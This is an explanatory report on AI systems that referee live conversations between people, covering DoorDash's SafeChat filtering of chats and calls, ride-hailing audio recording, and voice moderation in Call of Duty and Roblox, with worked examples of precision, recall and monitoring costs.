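# AI systems that referee live conversations between people

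## What does it mean for an AI to referee a conversation between people?

Suppose a customer phones the courier bringing a food order and threatens to hurt them. Software analysing the live call classifies the customer's words as a threat and disconnects the line. The American delivery company DoorDash runs a system that can end a call this way and prevent further contact between the two people (Pereira, 2025, *SafeChat*).

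A live referee is an AI system that monitors a conversation between people, judges what they say, and can act, or let its operator act, before the conversation ends. The operator is the company that runs the system, usually a platform or an employer, and it sets the rules. This definition excludes a chatbot that refuses to answer an abusive customer, because that conversation isn't between people, and a human supervisor listening in on a call-centre line, because no AI is judging what is said. A flag is the system's judgement that a message or stretch of speech probably breaks a rule. An intervention is anything the system then does to the conversation or to the people in it.

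An AI referee can intervene earlier in text than in voice. Software can briefly hold a typed message and check it before the other person sees it. A listener hears speech as the speaker says it, so a voice system can only limit what follows, as Pereira concedes.

The oldest chat filters compared typed words with a list of banned ones. Later systems used models trained on examples, but the label "AI" doesn't reliably indicate which method an operator is using. Match Group's *Tinder Introduces Are You Sure?* (2021) presented a warning screen on its dating app as AI, while IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* describes the same feature as relying on keyword detection until an upgrade to large language models in 2026. Voice moderation came later than chat filtering. In 2023 the publisher Activision began using ToxMod, a commercial voice moderation product, in its Call of Duty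 games, and in 2024 the games platform Roblox released its own voice safety classifier for other companies to use (Roblox 2024). Some of these systems rely on speech recognition to turn spoken words into text. Others also analyze the sound itself, and Roblox's *Inside the Tech* mentions an interest in using tone of voice to help infer a speaker's intent. DoorDash first moderated chat and had added phone calls by October 2025.

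### Three things that look similar

Most moderation on social media happens after other people have seen a post. A moderator or a program may then take it down, but Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, point out that it can spread in the meantime. Late removal still helps on a public page because it spares everyone who would have come across the post afterwards, but it doesn't help on a phone call, where the only listener has already heard what was said.

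Uber's audio recording looks much more like a live referee, but no software judges the conversation, and nobody at Uber hears it in time to interrupt. Riders across the UK got the feature in May 2026. When a rider presses record in the app, the phone stores an encrypted file that, according to Uber's *Audio Recording for riders*, nobody can play, including the rider. Uber can hear the file only if the rider attaches it to a safety report, and the app lets riders share audio only after the trip. Without a report, the phone deletes the file after 14 days.

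The Independent's *Uber launches new app feature to give riders ‘extra peace of mind’* (2026) and City AM's *Uber wants your journey on tape as safety concerns mount* both reported that Uber tells drivers if recording is active. But according to Uber's own page, it tells drivers only that a rider who has set up the feature may record, not when recording starts. Drivers can cancel after getting this notice without affecting their cancellation rate. Uber has another version that lets drivers record too and keeps the files for seven days.

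Recordings of this kind may still change how people behave. ITWeb's *inDrive strengthens safety with audio recording* (2026) describes a similar button that the ride-hailing company inDrive introduced in South Africa, mainly to calm disputes before they become complaints. Chen's *Uber now lets riders request drivers who are recording their trips* (2026) reports that Uber has begun offering this option in the United States, starting in Baltimore, Raleigh, Indianapolis and St. Louis. Uber's driver-side programme records every trip automatically once a driver turns it on, but Uber's *Why should you record your trips?* says that staff review full recordings only after a safety report, so any deterrent effect comes from the chance that a person will listen later.

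You can't tell whether a company runs a live referee from how long it keeps the audio. According to Roblox's *How can I stay safe while using voice chat?*, Roblox also deletes voice recordings after seven days, but only if nobody has reported a violation and its systems haven't detected one. Its software therefore checks speech even when nobody complains.

Note-taking assistants are the last type of system that resembles a referee but is not one. They transcribe and summarize meetings, often with the same speech recognition a referee would use, but they do not check whether participants follow a rule and cannot cut anyone off. An employer could make an assistant check for violations by adding a list of prohibited remarks and an automatic alert, and the people in the meeting might not notice.

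### From a private prompt to a ban

*Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the subject, reports that there is no agreed classification of interventions. But human moderators tend to follow an informal sequence, starting with mild measures and leaving discipline until last. Operators have built much the same sequence into software.

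The mildest form of refereeing is a private prompt before a message is sent. Tinder's "Are you sure?" screen appears when the software detects language that the recipient might find disrespectful, and the sender can then change the wording, according to Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021). The recipient never learns of the prompt, and nothing needs to be undone because the sender still decides what to send.

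A warning arrives after the speaker has sent or said something, and normally only the speaker sees it. DoorDash sends one to the author of an offensive chat message. Rec Room, a social game with voice chat, also starts with a friendly warning, according to Rec Room's *The State of Voice Moderation*. An operator can withdraw a mistaken warning, but this matters only if the warning would count towards a later penalty.

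Rewriting changes what the other people read. Roblox began rewriting profanity in March 2026, so "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the sender has still broken the rule, and repeated attempts still lead to penalties. Rewriting is gentler than blocking when it works, but a bad rewrite is arguably worse than a block, because the others read a sentence the speaker never wrote and cannot compare it with the original. The speaker can send a correction, but only after the substitute has been read.

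Blocking withholds the entire message. Roblox replaces it with a row of hash marks, so everyone can see that something is missing. If an operator leaves no marker, the recipient won't know that a message was blocked, and the sender may not either. The sender can usually rephrase the message and try again, but it may arrive too late. Roblox gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster, so the friend sees only hash marks.

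Muting stops a person from speaking or typing for a while. The muted person notices at once, but the others may not know why that person has gone quiet. On Roblox, mutes start short and get longer with each further violation. An operator can lift a mute early, but Roblox cautions in *Why am I getting warnings in chat?* that it might not be able to reverse short mutes immediately, so many probably expire before anyone has looked at the complaint.

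When software ends a call, both people know immediately, and both lose the conversation. A courier who has just been threatened may be glad it ended, but a courier whose customer swore at a broken lift has lost contact with the person who has the door code. Either person can call back unless the operator has also blocked further contact. DoorDash announced a more cautious approach for chat, in which the software automatically ends the conversation only if the order is already complete.

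Account penalties outlast the conversation and range from a short suspension to permanent removal. The other party may never hear of them. An operator can restore an account after an appeal, but the person has still lost access in the meantime, which for a courier means days without pay from that app. Human review, in which a person checks a flag before or after a penalty takes effect, is used most often for these penalties. DoorDash sends severe and repeated cases to human safety agents.

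Milder steps on this ladder can be harder to reverse than more severe ones. An operator can lift a suspension a week later, but can't restore a dropped call or make a teammate read the warning in time.

### Measuring how often the software is right

Korre and colleagues write that a moderator who fails to step in may let a quarrel escalate, while one who steps in needlessly can make the conversation more toxic. How often a referee makes each mistake depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

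Suppose customers and couriers exchange 1,000 messages, of which 20 are abusive. The base rate, the share of real violations among everything the system monitors, is 2 percent. The software scores each message, and the system flags or acts on those that score above a threshold the operator picks. Say it flags 16 of the 20 abusive messages and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

Recall is the share of real violations that the system catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 65, or about 25 percent. About three in four flags are therefore mistakes, even though the system leaves 95 percent of harmless messages alone.

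| Invented case | Abusive messages per 1,000 | Abusive messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 20 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| High threshold | 20 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Low threshold, rougher chat | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 80% |

Raising the threshold makes flags more reliable but lets more abuse through, so the right setting depends on what the system does when it flags a message. If it only asks the sender "Are you sure?", a mistaken flag delays them by a second or two, and the operator can set a low threshold. The same threshold would be reckless if a flag disconnected people from the conversation.

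Precision rises from 25 percent in the top row to 80 percent in the bottom row only because abuse is more common, not because the software is better. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), so when *b* is small, false positives make up most of the denominator. Real base rates can be well below 2 percent. The first two stages of DoorDash's original chat filter cleared about 99.8 percent of messages as safe. If only 0.2 percent of messages were abusive, the low-threshold filter in the table would have a precision of about 3 percent.

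Operators have ways around this. DoorDash gives its cheap first screen high recall and low precision, then passes doubtful messages to a slower, more exact model. Rec Room waits for several flags before it mutes or bans anyone. It reasons that if 5 percent of flags are wrong, a player with ten flags is guilty with almost exactly 100 percent probability. This holds only if the errors are independent, and they may well not be. If the software wrongly flags the way a player pronounces a word, it is likely to do so again. Talkative players also collect more false flags, so ten flags are weaker evidence against someone who has said more. At the high threshold in the table, a player who makes 10,000 harmless remarks would get about 50 flags.

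Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Many operators could start in observe-only mode, a trial period in which the system flags but takes no automatic action. DoorDash did this with phone calls while staff reviewed the flagged ones. Reviewing flagged calls shows how many flags are wrong. To find out how much abuse the system misses, someone has to review a sample of what it did not flag, as DoorDash did when testing an image filter.

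### Whose interests are at stake

The speaker wants the other person to receive the message as written or spoken, and wants a way to object if the software misreads it. The listener wants any abuse to stop but usually still needs the conversation, for example to get a door code or learn the next move in a game. In most conversations, each person takes both roles in turn.

The operator has its own reasons for refereeing conversations. Pereira lists lower customer support volume and better long-term retention, along with safety, among the benefits to DoorDash. An operator also sees errors differently from the people talking, because missed abuse may bring it complaints and bad publicity, while wrongly blocking a message mostly harms the person who wrote it.

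When an operator buys the software from a supplier, neither the speaker nor the listener has any say in whether the contract continues. Suppliers and operators both need recorded speech and chat to improve the models. Roblox says it may share anonymised recordings or transcripts with outside service providers for this purpose. DoorDash used about 10 million data points from its first months of filtering chat to train a cheaper model of its own.

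## How are messages and calls between drivers, couriers and customers refereed?

A courier and a customer deal with each other for an estimated 6 to 40 minutes, so if one turns abusive, a complaint that staff read the next morning comes too late to help. The estimate comes from Pereira, who leads DoorDash's trust and safety engineering team and described its referee, SafeChat, in a 2026 conference talk.

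DoorDash started by screening text messages. Gizmodo reported in 2022 that the software would look for threatening or offensive messages and offer the courier an immediate way out of the order. In March 2024 DoorDash introduced an upgrade, SafeChat+, which it said checked every in-app chat between couriers and customers, at more than 1,400 messages a minute, or about 2 million a day. By 2026 Pereira put the daily totals at over 4 million messages, 400,000 calls and 200,000 images.

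### How a message gets through

Pereira's team put cheap checks in front of expensive ones rather than send all of those messages to a large language model. She recalls that colleagues on the business side first suggested using the model for every message, which would be simple. But each query would take 2 to 10 seconds on average, which is too slow for chat, and DoorDash would be paying for 4 million queries a day.

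The engineering post that Pereira published in October 2025 covers two versions of the system. The original used three models in a row. The first, a free moderation service, had a threshold so low that it sent anything remotely doubtful to the next model, but it still cleared about 90 percent of messages. A fast, inexpensive language model checked the rest, and together the two cleared about 99.8 percent. The remaining 0.2 percent or so went to the slowest and most precise model, which scored each message from 0 to 5 separately for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored 4 or more in at least two categories, the courier could cancel the order.

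Scores are more useful to DoorDash than yes-or-no answers. Pereira points out that people asked whether a sentence is "unsafe" will probably disagree, because nobody has defined the word for them. A model answers more consistently when asked how threatening or profane the sentence is. Scores also let DoorDash change a threshold later, or treat swearing differently from threats, without rebuilding anything.

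The two-category rule could miss a serious threat. A customer who politely writes that they will be waiting with a knife might score 5 for threats and 0 for everything else, and the courier would get no offer to cancel unless the message also contained a few swear words. Pereira gives the rule only as an example, and in the 2026 talk a threat is enough by itself, so DoorDash has probably dropped the rule or never relied on it alone.

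After several months DoorDash had 10 million data points, which it used to train its own model to replace the first two checks. The team first trained the model on a mix of ordinary messages and messages that had led to complaints. People rarely complain about mild rudeness, so the training data contained almost nothing between pleasant and vile, and the model's scores were nearly all-or-nothing. The team then used a commercial moderation service to grade messages by how abusive they were, which added examples from the middle of the range.

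The internal model gives each message a safe score and an unsafe score that add up to 1. If the unsafe score is above 0.5, the message goes to the precise language model. Otherwise the software censors any swear words and delivers the message. When DoorDash's own servers fail, a slower outside service takes over.

Suppose a customer types a message that swears at a courier and threatens to punch them at the door. DoorDash's software first filters out messages that need no judgement, such as empty ones and common pleasantries. This one remains, so the internal model scores it, usually in under 300 milliseconds. If it gets 0.97 for unsafe, the precise model takes over, and the check can now last up to three seconds, during which the courier doesn't see the message. If the precise model gives it 4 for profanity, 5 for threats and 0 for sexual content, DoorDash blocks the message and offers the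 courier the chance to cancel. If the precise model finds nothing objectionable, the courier gets the message a few seconds late.

In the talk, Pereira sets out four levels of response:

| Severity | Example | Message | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Swearing | DoorDash censors the word and delivers the rest | Continues |
| Medium | An insult | DoorDash blocks it | Continues |
| High | A threat | DoorDash blocks it | The affected person can cancel without paying |
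| Very high | – | DoorDash blocks it and warns the sender | DoorDash cancels it |

The courier receives the offer to cancel in the chat and as a push notification. According to DoorDash's help page for couriers, they can give up the order if they haven't collected it, cancel it if they have, or dismiss the offer and finish the delivery. The app shows what they will be paid if they give up or cancel the order. Doing either closes the chat, stops the customer from contacting them, and doesn't lower their rating. DoorDash also won't send them that customer's orders in future. At the highest level of severity, DoorDash cancels the order without giving the courier a choice.

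After the food has arrived and the order can no longer be cancelled, DoorDash may block an abusive message to the courier and end the chat. The courier learns only that the conversation has closed. Staff investigate even if the courier never saw the message.

Photos go through a separate check, which adds about half a second. DoorDash spent two weeks testing an outside image service and rejected it because it flagged too many harmless pictures. The replacement sorts images into finer categories, and DoorDash can set a different threshold for each.

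It is less clear how much of this people check. In 2024 DoorDash promised that its trust and safety team would investigate every incident the tool identified, but it didn't respond when Customer Experience Dive asked how many workers would review the flagged conversations. According to the 2025 post, human agents review severe or repeated offences, which sounds like fewer incidents than DoorDash first promised to investigate.

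### What the cheap check misses

Having the internal model settle nearly everything alone saves money but makes its mistakes hard to correct. If it clears an abusive message, that message never reaches the precise model. Overall recall is therefore the internal model's recall multiplied by the precise model's recall on the messages it receives. If both figures were 90 percent, the pair would catch 81 percent of abuse, and even a perfect second model couldn't raise that above 90 percent.

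DoorDash ran into this problem with abbreviations in abusive messages. The language model may well have interpreted them correctly, but the internal model classified the messages as harmless and let them through. Pereira had to collect enough of these messages to retrain the internal model, which was in its ninth version by the time of the talk.

Her team usually finds such gaps through complaints. A human safety agent tells the engineers that an abusive message got through, and they look for the pattern behind it. Most complaints turned out to be about disrespect, not danger, so DoorDash added a score for disrespect. The team can't find unreported abuse this way, and many people probably don't report someone they deal with for only six minutes.

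DoorDash's figures leave it uncertain how many unsafe messages never reach the precise model. Pereira says in the talk that an early analysis found a small single-digit percentage of messages to be unsafe. But she writes in her post that the internal model handles 99.8 percent of messages alone, which leaves 0.2 percent, or about 8,000 a day at the 2026 volume, for the precise model. If 2 percent of messages were unsafe, at least nine in ten of those would never reach the precise model.

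There are innocent explanations. The early analysis relied on a free moderation service, and Pereira says the one in her post has low precision, so the analysis may have counted many harmless messages as unsafe. The software also censors ordinary swearing without using the precise model. The talk gives a much looser figure, under 10 percent, for the share of messages that go to the language model. Still, nobody outside DoorDash could work out SafeChat's recall from these numbers.

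### Why phone calls are harder

DoorDash lets the sound of a call through and analyses it at the same time. In theory, it could delay speech until the software had checked it, but a three-second gap before every reply would ruin the conversation. A radio station can broadcast a phone-in several seconds late and bleep out an obscenity because the audience at home isn't answering.

The software examines the words, tone of voice and context, in several languages, and labels what it finds with a category and a confidence score. It alerts the moderation service only when it detects something harmful, so the courier has already heard the threat by then. DoorDash can hang up, block further contact, and cancel the order or offer to cancel it.

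Pereira's post classes chat as a "synchronous" channel and phone calls as "asynchronous". The labels seem to refer to how the software runs its checks rather than how quickly people reply to each other. The software holds a chat message until it has the result of the check, but lets a call continue while the check runs in the background.

Acting late can still help when a courier is threatened on the way to a delivery, because the courier hasn't met the customer yet. Cancelling the order may do more good than ending the call, since a courier who still has the delivery has to go to the customer's door.

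According to InfoQ's *DoorDash Applies AI to Safety across Chat and Calls*, DoorDash kept the voice system in observe-only mode until staff had adjusted the categories and thresholds and considered the results reliable. The article doesn't give the accuracy standard the system had to meet. It would need to be strict, because at 400,000 calls a day, wrongly ending one call in a thousand would cut off 400 conversations daily.

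### Couriers can leave more easily than customers

When SafeChat+ launched in 2024, couriers could cancel an abusive customer's order in the app, while customers with an abusive courier could contact support by chat or phone. The difference makes some sense because couriers have to walk up to a stranger's door, but customers are also vulnerable because the courier knows where they live.

DoorDash's later accounts suggest that the gap has narrowed. According to the 2025 post, DoorDash often lets "the Dasher or consumer" (Dashers are couriers) cancel or reassign a delivery without cost or penalty, though the rules may vary with the victim's role and the stage of the delivery. According to the 2026 talk, "the affected party" can cancel without paying, which suggests that the option covers customers, since they pay for orders.

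But on its safety page, DoorDash still tells customers to report safety problems to support by phone or online chat, or through prompts in the app after the order is complete. Those prompts appear too late to help a customer avoid the courier on that order, though DoorDash may later block that courier from the customer's future orders. Customers can probably cancel in the app in some cases, but the clear published instructions are for couriers.

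### From abuse to fraud

DoorDash credits SafeChat with roughly halving incidents of verbal abuse. It later scrapped the original software, after other teams had begun asking for their own versions to check profile pictures or food reviews, or to spot fraud in chats and phone calls. Pereira's group kept the idea of a cheap check followed by an expensive one and built a general platform around it, which Pereira calls Alchemy in *After It Works*. Teams can now use it to assemble their own checks without writing code.

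Fraud is harder to judge than abuse. A customer who promises to pay the courier on arrival may be running a scam, or may just want to add a tip for a favour. Before using a new check, a team can run it on past conversations and have people mark each result as right or wrong. Pereira trusts a sample of about a thousand. When DoorDash asked for more, reviewers started answering carelessly.

The platform also trains the cheap classifier on the language model's judgements. This reduces costs and delays over time, though it presumably teaches the classifier some of the language model's mistakes. A courier's conversation with a customer may now go through checks unrelated to safety.

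### What ride-hailing companies do with speech

A ride-hailing company could referee calls and messages before pickup just as DoorDash does. After pickup, the driver and passenger are in the same car, so there is no call to disconnect. Software that detected a threat could at most sound a warning, alert staff or the emergency services, or offer to end the trip. The features that Uber, inDrive, Bolt, Yandex, Grab and DiDi's Australian service have announced for speech in the car simply record it.

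Uber has added video to its audio recording with Record My Ride, which films the trip through the front camera of the driver's phone. The feature launched in San Francisco in 2023 and in the rest of the United States a year later, according to *Uber Pilots Recorded Rides* (Faisal, 2026). In the four pilot cities that Chen lists, riders can choose a filmed car at no extra charge. In August 2026, Holt (2026), in *Uber will let parents peek through a driver's selfie camera*, reported that parents would be able to watch live while a teenager is travelling, so the observer would be a person rather than an AI system.

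On inDrive in South Africa, recordings can serve as evidence in disputes. ITWeb reports that Ashif Black, the company's representative there, attributes many disputes to confusion over pick-up points, waiting times or routes. A recording can help settle disputes like these, even though an AI referee that checks for abuse might find nothing to flag.

DiDi's Australian app also lets both riders and drivers record from pickup to drop-off. DiDi doesn't notify either of them when the other is recording, whereas Uber warns drivers that a rider may be. If somebody files a safety report, DiDi's incident response team can listen to the recording. Yandex Go, a Russian app, gives drivers a "conflict" button that records up to 10 minutes. Drivers can send the file to support, and Yandex says an employee then contacts them to ask what happened.

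Companies and reporters sometimes call audio recorders "AI" too. In 2023, Bolt introduced a feature in several Polish cities that made an encrypted recording when a driver or passenger started it and kept the file for 24 hours. OECD's *Bolt Tests In-Car Audio Recording Feature, Raising Privacy Concerns in Poland* (2023) lists it under AI incidents and hazards as "AI or automated recording technology", a phrase that could also describe a recorder without AI. Romero's *Grab taps AI for safety* (2024) reports that Grab introduced opt-in audio recording in the Philippines together with selfie checks for drivers. The "AI" in that title describes the selfie checks better than the recordings.

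DiDi may have gone further in China. In 2018 it made consent to audio recording a condition of new rides, according to Dai in *China's Didi Chuxing rolls out in-car audio recording*. At a 2019 exhibition in Suzhou, it showed a system that collected in-car voice, location and face images in real time, EqualOcean reported. Software could use such a feed to judge a conversation as it happens, but a company could also just store it. The exhibition is therefore weak evidence that DiDi referees conversations, and it is several years old.

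Other safety systems use motion and trip data instead of speech. DiDi's "escort" system, launched in 2017, uses the phone's motion sensors and GPS to assess how a driver is driving. Uber's RideCheck and Lyft's Smart Trip Check-In use trip data to detect events such as an unexpected long stop, and then ask the people in the car whether they need help. These systems intervene during the trip and may catch a driver who has turned off the route and parked somewhere remote, but they can't detect insults or threats from a driver who stays on the route.

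### Buying a referee

Modulate, the company behind ToxMod, markets ready-made call moderation software to delivery and ride-hailing companies. According to its sales page, *Voice Intelligence for Gig & Last-Mile Delivery*, the software can detect threats during a phone call and automatically cancel the order before the driver and customer meet. Modulate also claims that a platform can identify and address up to 100 times more bad behaviour before it leads to a physical encounter, but it doesn't explain what it is comparing this with. These claims don't show how well the software works on real delivery calls.

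Modulate also offers fraud detection to the same platforms. It advertises alerts for impersonation, refund abuse and false claims about deliveries, and automatic summaries of flagged calls for fraud teams. An operator that buys the software to protect couriers could therefore also use it to investigate them.

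## How are voice and text chat refereed in online games?

Modulate, which now sells call moderation to delivery companies, began in the games industry. In 2018 its founders were offering studios software that let players change their voices. The studios wanted help with abuse instead, and they first asked for something that would make every female player sound male, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *Hearing the Problem* (2025), a New York University case study. Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, didn't think innocent players should have to hide who they are. The company reworked its models to detect abuse and turned them into ToxMod, which Activision uses in its Call of Duty shooting games.

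Studios lose players to what the industry calls toxicity, meaning abusive or disruptive behaviour. Kowert's *The Toxicity Tax* (2026) surveyed 1,945 adults who play online games in six countries. Two-thirds said they had turned off voice chat because of toxic interactions, and 45 percent had left a match or a game for good because of how another player treated them. The answers are self-reported, and the survey included only English speakers, even in China and Japan. Still, turning off voice chat is a sacrifice in a fast team game, where players use it to coordinate.

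### Why studios don't wait for complaints

A studio can leave conversations alone until someone reports a problem. Epic Games does this in Rocket League, a football game played with cars. According to its *Voice and Text Reporting in Rocket League*, Epic can't access any voice audio unless voice reporting is on and someone in the conversation submits a report. This keeps Epic out of most conversations, but it also means Epic doesn't find out about problems that nobody reports.

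Activision tells players that it monitors voice chat to act on bad behaviour that nobody has reported. A lot of abuse does seem to go unreported. According to Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024), only 1 in 5 users reported the abuse its voice system found.

Activision's one-in-five figure could mean the share of listeners who report abuse or the share of incidents that get reported. If each listener has a one-in-five chance of reporting and five people hear the abuse, about two-thirds of incidents would produce at least one report, assuming the listeners decide independently. If only one incident in five is reported, the studio never hears about the other four. Activision goes on to discuss cases that go unreported, so it probably means incidents.

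Many of the reports that players do submit are no use to moderators. Modulate (2024) says ToxMod found actionable evidence of a rule violation in about 23 percent of player reports in two Call of Duty games. Treated as flags, those reports have a precision of about 23 percent, and moderators who relied on them would spend most of their time on reports without such evidence.

Some of the other 77 percent of reports may have been true. The reports were checked using ToxMod, so a report of real abuse that the software missed would count as having no evidence. Modulate also benefits if few player reports hold up, because it sells the alternative to them.

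### From a shout to a mute

Call of Duty's text chat is easier to moderate than its voice chat. Microsoft's Community Sift checks text in near real time, and the October edition of Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) reported over 45 million blocked messages in less than a year. By then, text moderation covered 20 languages, while voice moderation covered three, with two more about to be added. Audio also costs far more to process. Pappas told Olaizola Rosenblat that a company could process millions of tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) for the price of an hour of audio.

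ToxMod therefore starts with a light check, which Modulate calls triage, and saves closer analysis for conversations that look bad. Pappas compares triage to listening from a distance, without recording and transcribing every word. The software checks for early signs of trouble, such as shouting or crying, a player who has become unusually quiet, or an unfamiliar adult drawing a child into a one-to-one conversation. Some of these signs come from the victim, so a player's silence may be good evidence that someone else has broken a rule.

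When triage finds something, ToxMod analyses the exchange more closely. According to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation on the Call of Duty Player*, this analysis takes account of slang, tone of voice, cultural references and the conversation between the players to tell competitive banter from harassment.

Accounts differ on whether ToxMod uses speech recognition. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that it analyses sound directly rather than transcribing it. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) lists transcribed content among the things ToxMod analyses. Both could be right if ToxMod transcribes only the clips that triage picks out.

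Modulate's ToxMod can rate the same word differently depending on how other players react to it. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* quotes the company's policy on the n-word, which some Black players use in a friendly way among themselves. ToxMod rates the word much more severely when it clearly offends others in the chat than when it seems a natural part of the conversation. This is better than a word list, but ToxMod could rate an insult too mildly if an offended player laughs along to avoid becoming the next target.

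Modulate says that ToxMod doesn't identify speakers or create voiceprints, but that it may rate certain offences more severely if it detects a speaker who sounds like a young child.

ToxMod then sends likely violations to Activision. At the 2023 launch, Activision told players that the system "only submits reports about toxic behavior", each with a category and a severity rating, and that Activision decides on the penalty. Modulate also says that Activision's human moderators receive these cases. Offenders can lose voice and text chat everywhere in the game, and repeat offenders face further restrictions.

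It is harder to tell how many penalties a person reviews today. Activision's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) counts over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties since the game Black Ops 6 came out in October 2024. That is roughly 40,000 actions a day, and spending one minute on each would take more than 600 hours of work daily. Activision could pay for that, but the total includes text chat and usernames, and the company describes its username checks as instant, so software presumably handles many cases alone. The report describes ToxMod as part of a "detection layer" connected to Activision's own enforcement systems, but doesn't state that a person checks every penalty.

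Human review also takes time. If a moderator reaches a clip 20 minutes after ToxMod flagged it, the match may be over, and a mute will protect the offender's next teammates instead of the people who heard the abuse. In its progress reports, Activision calls the protection real-time but doesn't give a typical delay between an offence and a mute.

Olaizola Rosenblat's case study includes a fictional scenario in which the system temporarily restricts a suspected extremist recruiter while a moderator reviews the recording and transcript. This would stop a recruiter from chatting during the review, but some innocent players would lose chat until a moderator cleared them. The scenario also doesn't match what Activision told players in 2023, so it's weak evidence of how Call of Duty moderates chat.

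Muting offenders late may still be worthwhile if they would otherwise continue in the next match. In Activision's latest figures, exposure to harmful voice chat is about 40 percent lower than in comparable earlier periods (Kicevski, *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure*, 2026).

### Choosing whom to monitor

Even light checks add up when millions of people are talking, and a studio may not want to monitor every player in every match. Morrier and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) devised a way to choose which players to monitor.

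They value detecting toxic speech at 1 and set a cost, *c*, for monitoring one player for one match. Monitoring a player who turns out to be toxic is worth 1 − *c*, monitoring anyone else loses *c*, and not monitoring is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the player will be toxic, monitoring is worth *p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which simplifies to *p* − *c*. So the studio should monitor whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

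The trouble is that nobody knows *p* when a game has just come out. The algorithm estimates it from eight facts available before the match:

- the player's skill
- the average skill gap with opponents
- the average skill gap with teammates
- whether any teammates are in the player's party, a group that has chosen to play together
- the share of teammates who are in that party
- the number of matches the player has already played in that session
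- the number of reports against the player in the past 24 hours
- the number of reports the player has filed in the past 24 hours

It then adds an exploration bonus, which is larger when the estimate is less certain. The full rule is to monitor a player if:

estimated chance of toxicity + *δ* × standard error of the estimate > *c*

The studio picks *δ*, which determines how much monitoring it will do just to learn. In an invented example, suppose *c* is 0.004 and the algorithm estimates a player's chance of being toxic at 0.003. On that estimate alone, the studio would not monitor the player's match. But if it has little data on similar players, the bonus might be 0.002, which brings the total to 0.005, more than *c*, so the studio monitors the match. The algorithm updates its estimates at the end of each day. As data accumulates, the bonus shrinks and the studio stops monitoring players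 who are unlikely to be toxic.

Morrier and colleagues tested the rule on 207 million past records from the month after Modern Warfare III came out in November 2023. Each record covered one player in one match. ToxMod had monitored these matches, so the researchers could simulate monitoring only some of the players and count what the studio would have missed. They compared their rule with a simpler method that picks players at random and keeps monitoring anyone it catches once.

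| Share of records monitored | Toxic behaviour caught by the simpler method | Toxic behaviour caught by the Caltech rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 30% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 66% | 85% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% |

The rule helps most when the studio can monitor about a third of players, and makes little difference when it can monitor nearly everyone. Morrier and colleagues conclude that the circumstances of a match predict toxicity better than a player's past behaviour. That may be too strong, because the simpler method had only a month to build up players' records. It might work better for a studio with years of history.

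The percentages in the table are also shares of what ToxMod flagged, and ToxMod misses some abuse. If it caught 70 percent of the abuse in the chat it monitored, a studio that used the rule to monitor 30 percent of players would catch about 50 percent of all abuse.

Other things being equal, players with a friend from their party on the team had nearly five times the odds of a toxicity flag. But the eight facts used as predictors don't include how much a player talks, and people probably talk more among friends. Friends also insult each other for fun, and ToxMod may have wrongly flagged some of that as abuse.

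Reporting abuse can also make a player more likely to be monitored, even if they have never said anything abusive. ToxMod flagged players slightly more often if they had recently filed reports, perhaps because people who suffer abuse sometimes respond with abuse.

The paper doesn't say that Activision has adopted the rule. Activision does credit Caltech's research with shortening the time it takes to penalise players.

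### Roblox warns the speaker directly

Roblox gives its software more authority than Activision said it gave ToxMod at launch. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes a system with two models. One detects violations in speech, and the other determines the consequence, which is a warning at first and something more drastic later. The speaker is notified of the warning, apparently without a moderator's approval. Activision also sends warnings, but Roblox's system is faster. Mistakenly notifying a speaker also does much less harm than mistakenly muting them.

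At its busiest, Roblox's voice system handles 10,000 requests a second, according to the company's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), so people could hardly check each one first. In two years the system has gone from five categories of violation to eight, and from 94.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to 320 million. It is still small compared with the large language models behind chatbots, which helps keep it fast.

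Many voice moderation systems transcribe speech and then run a text classifier on the transcript. Transcription takes the most computation, so Liu, Nandwana and colleagues developed a method at Roblox that needs transcripts only during training (*Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, 2024).

Software cuts recordings of real voice chat into short clips and transcribes them. A text classifier then labels each transcript with categories such as profanity, bullying or racism, so people don't have to listen to thousands of hours of abuse.

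The researchers then train an audio model on two tasks at once. It has to predict the labels from the sound alone. It also has to represent each clip, as a list of numbers, in a way that resembles a text model's representation of the same words more than it resembles the representations of other clips' transcripts. This alignment pushes the audio model to capture what a sentence means as well as how it sounds. Training reduces a combined measure of error, or loss:

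total loss = *α* × classification loss + (1 − *α*) × alignment loss

The best English model had an *α* of 0.1, which put 90 percent of the weight on alignment with the text. After training, the classifier needs only audio.

Alignment helped most with racist speech, where it raised average precision, a score out of 100 that summarises precision across different thresholds, from 66 to 77. The score for bullying rose from 37 to only 41, and the score for profanity, already 94, rose by a point or two.

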